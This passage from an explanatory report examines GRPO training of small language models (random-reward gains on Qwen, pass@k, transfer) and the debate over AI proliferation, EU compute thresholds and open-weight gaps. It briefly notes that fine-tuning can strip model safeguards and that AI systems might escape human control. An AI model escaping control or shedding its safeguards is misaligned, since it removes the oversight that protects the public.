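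Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found an extreme case of dependence on the starting model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Its accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, reports in *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that rewarding only wrong answers also added more than 20 points. Llama models and the fully open OLMo models often gained nothing from such rewards.

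Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. Random rewards should cancel out on average, but clipping restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 is capped at 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 has a cap of 1.08, which it can never reach. Training therefore strengthens the model's existing habits. One of Qwen's habits was reasoning by writing Python-like code without running it. The share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%, and for Qwen this habit is associated with better results.

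That explanation cannot apply where clipping has no effect, as with TRL's single update per set of answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, lists two others. One is that Qwen had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could supply the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that the effect depends on how strong the starting model is, since some models outside the Qwen family also gain. The review leaves the question open.

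Prompting may explain much of the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues' model rose from 49.4% to about 71% with random rewards, but Liu and colleagues got 69% from the same model without training, just by removing the prompt template. Rewarding correct answers took it to 78.5%, so real feedback did add something.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also found that the prompt matters. It trained an OLMo 2 model, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. Since neither the strings nor the rewards contained mathematics, the instruction must have drawn on something the models already knew.

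These findings are a good reason to distrust gains on older maths benchmarks, especially with Qwen. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends a run with random rewards as a control. The findings cast less doubt on the Countdown results, since a model cannot have memorised puzzles made from random numbers.

### New ability or better sampling

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts can, in one sense, already solve it. Researchers measure this with pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

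$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 1%, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is 92%. If training raises *p* to 50%, the single-attempt score becomes fifty times as high, but the score for 256 attempts can only rise from 92% to 100%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models over repeated attempts at the same problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes good solutions more frequent but narrows the range of problems a model can solve.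 Distillation did extend that range.

A base model with hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck mattered more on the 2024 AIME, where the base model had a sound solution for five of six questions and the trained model for four of six.

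*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the same objection and tested it on a larger scale. It used another language model to judge the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

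They also showed why a reward for the final answer can improve the steps. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share *p* of the model's answers are soundly reasoned and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantage of a soundly reasoned answer is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

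This is positive, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the program never reads it. But the argument applies only if *p* is above zero, so it does not explain how a model could acquire reasoning it never produces.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models closer to hobbyist size. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. They then added a teacher's worked solutions for 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, in each of three rounds of training. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models. In this experiment, extending the limit therefore took a small amount of distillation.

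For ordinary training of small models, Yue and colleagues' account fits the evidence best. The improvement still isn't trivial, because someone who asks a question once has little use for a model that answers it correctly one time in a hundred. Even someone who asks many times may have no way to tell which answer is right.

### Whether the gains extend beyond maths

Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, trained three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with LoRA. They trained separate versions on maths, science multiple-choice questions and programming, then tested each version on other benchmarks of the same kind:

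| Training data | Comparisons in which the trained model did better |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 58 of 72 |
| ARC (science multiple choice) | 28 of 72 |
| OpenCoder (programming) | 17 of 36 |

The maths results suggest that training on easy problems can help with harder ones. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 improved from 70.8% to 75.7% on MATH500 after training only on GSM8K. Its score on the 2026 AIME rose from 1.3% to 6.2%, a gain of less than two questions out of 30. The model could not have memorised those questions because the exam took place after its release. The other two models scored almost nothing on the AIME before or after training.

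Outside maths, training hurt about as often as it helped. On MMLU-STEM, a set of science and maths questions, Ghosh and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model improved from 40.1% to 41.6% with one attempt but fell from 68.8% to 63.6% with five. This is the narrowing that Yue and colleagues described, and here it appears with only five attempts. However, multiple-choice questions are easier to guess, so a model that varies its answers more has an advantage with five attempts.

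Some of the failures in programming came from the training settings. A 4-billion-parameter model's score on APPS, a coding benchmark, fell from 8.8% to 6.3% after training. When Ghosh and colleagues trained fewer parts of the model and gave correctness more weight in the reward, the score rose to 11.8%. Similar adjustments did little to improve scores on multiple-choice questions, perhaps because those depend more on knowledge.

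Ghosh and colleagues trained each version on the same subject they tested it on, so their results do not show whether learning maths makes a small model better at programming or science. Dang and Ngo tested only maths, and said they did not know whether the gains would carry over to other subjects.

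## What cheap training changes about who can build capable AI

Someone with a gaming GPU can train a small model to do better at a task, provided the model already has some ability at it. In early 2025, some commentators took DeepSeek's results as proof that nobody could stop advanced AI from spreading. Others replied that the expensive parts of building it still cost as much as before.

### The argument that proliferation is certain

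Jack Clark headlined the January 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Import AI 397*, "DeepSeek means AI proliferation is guaranteed". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic and was its head of policy at the time. His argument is mainly about distillation. DeepSeek had fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1, which made the models strong reasoners without any large-scale reinforcement learning of their own.

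Clark concluded that controlling AI requires controlling chips and electricity and also keeping the written reasoning of strong models from leaking. OpenAI had made such leaks harder by hiding the reasoning from users. Once DeepSeek released R1's weights, anyone could generate this kind of reasoning, so Clark considered these controls "moot".

Reinforcement learning at home is a smaller part of his case. He noted that DeepSeek had also published its training method, and pointed to a YouTube video of someone applying it to a Llama model.

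Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, also thought the methods would spread quickly. In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*, he described R1 as a collection of engineering tricks that other teams could easily copy. He expected American innovations to reach other countries, including hostile ones, within a few months. He still called for a global ban on developing dangerous artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as smart as any human, because he expected its developers to lose control of it.

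### The argument that the important inputs are still scarce

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from DeepSeek. Before R1-Zero, the company tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that neither improved meaningfully on the AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves and could not use the extra text well. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more, and it advised other researchers to start with large models.

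DeepSeek had better results with Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, which it trained for about 10,000 steps, whereas Unsloth's example stopped after 250. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 exam, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruct version. Alibaba had released the starting model before OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, so it is unlikely to have learned to reason from a reasoning model's answers. Small models can therefore gain from reinforcement learning alone, at least with a suitable starting model and a long run.

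DeepSeek's models also seemed cheap partly because the widely quoted training cost of under $6 million leaves out much of the spending. Charles Mok explains in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that the figure is for training V3, the model released before R1, and assumes a rental price of $2 per hour for each chip. It excludes earlier research and failed experiments, as well as the cost of buying chips, which Mok puts at well over $100 million. DeepSeek named limited computing power as its main constraint, and Mok argues that the United States should keep restricting chip exports to China.

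The journalist Garrison Lovely reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also thought the savings were about what past progress in algorithms would predict, and that researchers at leading American companies agreed. If so, the largest companies could make similar savings and spend them on stronger models. Lovely still thinks followers can now catch up faster and more cheaply by using published methods or distilling closed models.

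### The argument for preparing

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how falling costs can help small developers without removing the leaders' advantage. They write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on computing:

$$p = f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

Here *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. Both kinds of improvement lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The same improvements also increase the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect.

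If an improvement halves the cost of training, a hobbyist with $100 can do what used to take $200, and a company with $100 million can do what used to take $200 million. The hobbyist can train models with abilities they couldn't afford before, but the company is still ahead and will normally discover new abilities first.

The biggest spenders' lead shrinks on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so more spending brings almost no benefit and everyone else can catch up. GSM8K scores also have a ceiling, so they are a poor guide to whether hobbyists are catching up in general.

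Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from the same falling costs in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced AI may help terrorists attack infrastructure or make biological weapons. But these risks depend on a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly once someone has done it. She says it often takes only a couple of years for something that needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a high-end gaming chip. She argues that blocking access permanently would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and would still fail.

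Toner proposes that governments prepare for a dangerous AI ability during what she calls an "adaptation buffer", the time between when experts can clearly forecast the ability and when it is widely available. Governments could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help infrastructure operators improve their security. They could also lengthen the buffer by improving forecasts or delaying the open release of the most capable models.

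Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling which systems developers build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

Toner acknowledges that adaptation may fail, because progress may be too fast or the defences too hard to build. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

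### How capability spreads

These views differ partly over how much a person can gain by training a model at home with reinforcement learning, compared with fine-tuning it on a stronger model's output or downloading an existing model. DeepSeek compared the first two methods most directly. It trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on maths, programming and science problems. It also fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on the 800,000 examples generated with R1, without reinforcement learning.

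| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Distillation did better on every test, by the widest margin on the hardest maths. It was also far cheaper for whoever trained the smaller model. That comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, and someone has to pay for a strong teacher before anyone can distil from it. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but said further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

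A distilled model can be strong in one subject and weak in others. DeepSeek's smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored three times as high as OpenAI's GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, at 28.9%, but did much worse than GPT-4o on science questions (33.8% against 49.9%) and programming (16.9% against 32.9%). Clark's claim is therefore better supported for the larger models than for those that fit easily on a cheap graphics card.

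Sky-T1 and s1, two low-cost projects often grouped with the R1 replications, also used distillation. A team at the University of California, Berkeley released Sky-T1 on 10 January 2025, ten days before R1, so it was not a replication. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 17,000 answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba, for less than $450. The s1 team, led from Stanford University, used the same starting model and only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a version of Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 cards.

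Both projects support Clark's argument about leaked reasoning, and s1 needed only a small fraction of the examples he had in mind. They show how cheaply a good 32-billion-parameter model can learn the habits of a model that already reasons, but they provide little evidence about what a model can discover through its own attempts.

Downloading a finished model is easier still, so a hobbyist who just wanted a good maths model had no reason to train one. DeepSeek's distilled models had been available for more than two weeks when Unsloth published its notebooks. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5% on the 2024 AIME and was small enough in 4-bit form to run on an ordinary gaming card.

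The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

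*How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a longer gap than Raschka's three months. It put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions, possibly because developers of open models tune them more closely to well-known tests. If so, Raschka's figure may understate the gap.

Cybersecurity matters more for Toner's argument, since it is one of the dangers she wants governments to prepare for. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The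 two groups used different tests, so the later figure doesn't mean the gap has grown.

Defenders therefore have roughly half a year after a closed model's release, plus any warning they had beforehand. They can fix some software in that time with the new model's help, but it is very little time to change how thousands of hospitals or water companies manage their computers. Toner is probably right that permanent denial would fail, but gaps this short make her alternative difficult too.

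Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applies Clark's argument to 2026. The debate is over who should be allowed to use Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. The newsletter argues that it is no longer possible to keep hacking abilities like those of Mythos from malicious users, and it cites freely available models rather than people training their own.

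More people can use and modify very capable models than in early 2025, but the leading open-weight models still come from organisations that can afford to train them, and most hobbyists can't run them at home. Ergo, for example, has 1.1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 550GB even in 4-bit form. Clark was right that the results would spread, but those who stress scarce inputs have the stronger argument about who can build these models.

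### What rules based on computing power can detect

Some laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a sign of how much scrutiny it needs. The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the organisation legally responsible for it. Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this happens when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission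 expected few current modifications to reach that threshold.

A hobbyist's training run comes nowhere near it. The T4, the card that Google's Colab offers free, can perform at most about 65 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Twelve hours at that speed gives

$$12 \times 3{,}600 \times 6.5 \times 10^{13} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{18}\ \text{operations}$$

and real training runs well below the maximum. A standard estimate for the original model is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a third of its training computation is

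$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{23}\ \text{operations}$$

This is about 85,000 times as much as the twelve-hour run. One T4 would have to work at full speed for 117 years to reach it.

If someone modifying a model does not know how much compute was used to train the original and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed number. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. A T4 GPU would take about 16 years to reach even the lower threshold.

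The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But stronger penalties don't make small training runs easier to detect.

This hardly matters for a gaming card, because the training adds so little to what the model could already do. A professional run that also stays under the threshold is a more serious problem. DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero and R1 from V3's base model took about 147,000 chip-hours, roughly 5% of the 2.788 million that Mok quotes for V3 itself. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, about twice V3's 39.2%.

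If another company had done the same to V3, its training would have fallen far below the one-third threshold, even though the change in capability was plainly significant. Chip-hours only roughly approximate operations, but the margin is wide. The one-third rule is only a presumption, so the Commission can still judge such a case individually, but it would have to learn of the model and test what it can do.

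Toner thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight graphics cards in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build the clusters that train the most advanced models. Similarly, regulators can use rules based on computation to identify the developer of a large base model before it releases the weights, but they can hardly detect what other people do with the model afterward. Pilz and colleagues call releasing the weights irreversible, and recommend that large developers test for dangerous abilities and share what they find with governments.

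### What home training is good for

A hobbyist who trains a model on one narrow task may still end up with something that no company offers. GRPO suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as filling in a fixed data format, writing database queries or solving a particular kind of puzzle. The Countdown models, for example, became good at one puzzle without becoming better chatbots. For a task like this, the model only has to be accurate enough and cheap to run, even if the best closed models are more capable in general.

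Pilz and colleagues expect small companies to specialise because the leaders keep their advantage in general ability. They cite finance and coding models that beat GPT-4 in their own fields but fall well short of it overall. They also expect individuals, whose interests are more varied, to try a wider range of uses than companies do. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive work, such as automating back-office tasks, and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields.

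Users who can modify an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards, and fine-tuning can weaken them, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

Cheap training could matter much more if the methods improved. Toner worries that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to adapt, because people would already have the weights. The small replications of R1 are not an example of this, since their gains were mostly in maths and puzzles and depended heavily on the starting model. But the open-weight models of late 2026 are far stronger than the ones those projects started from.
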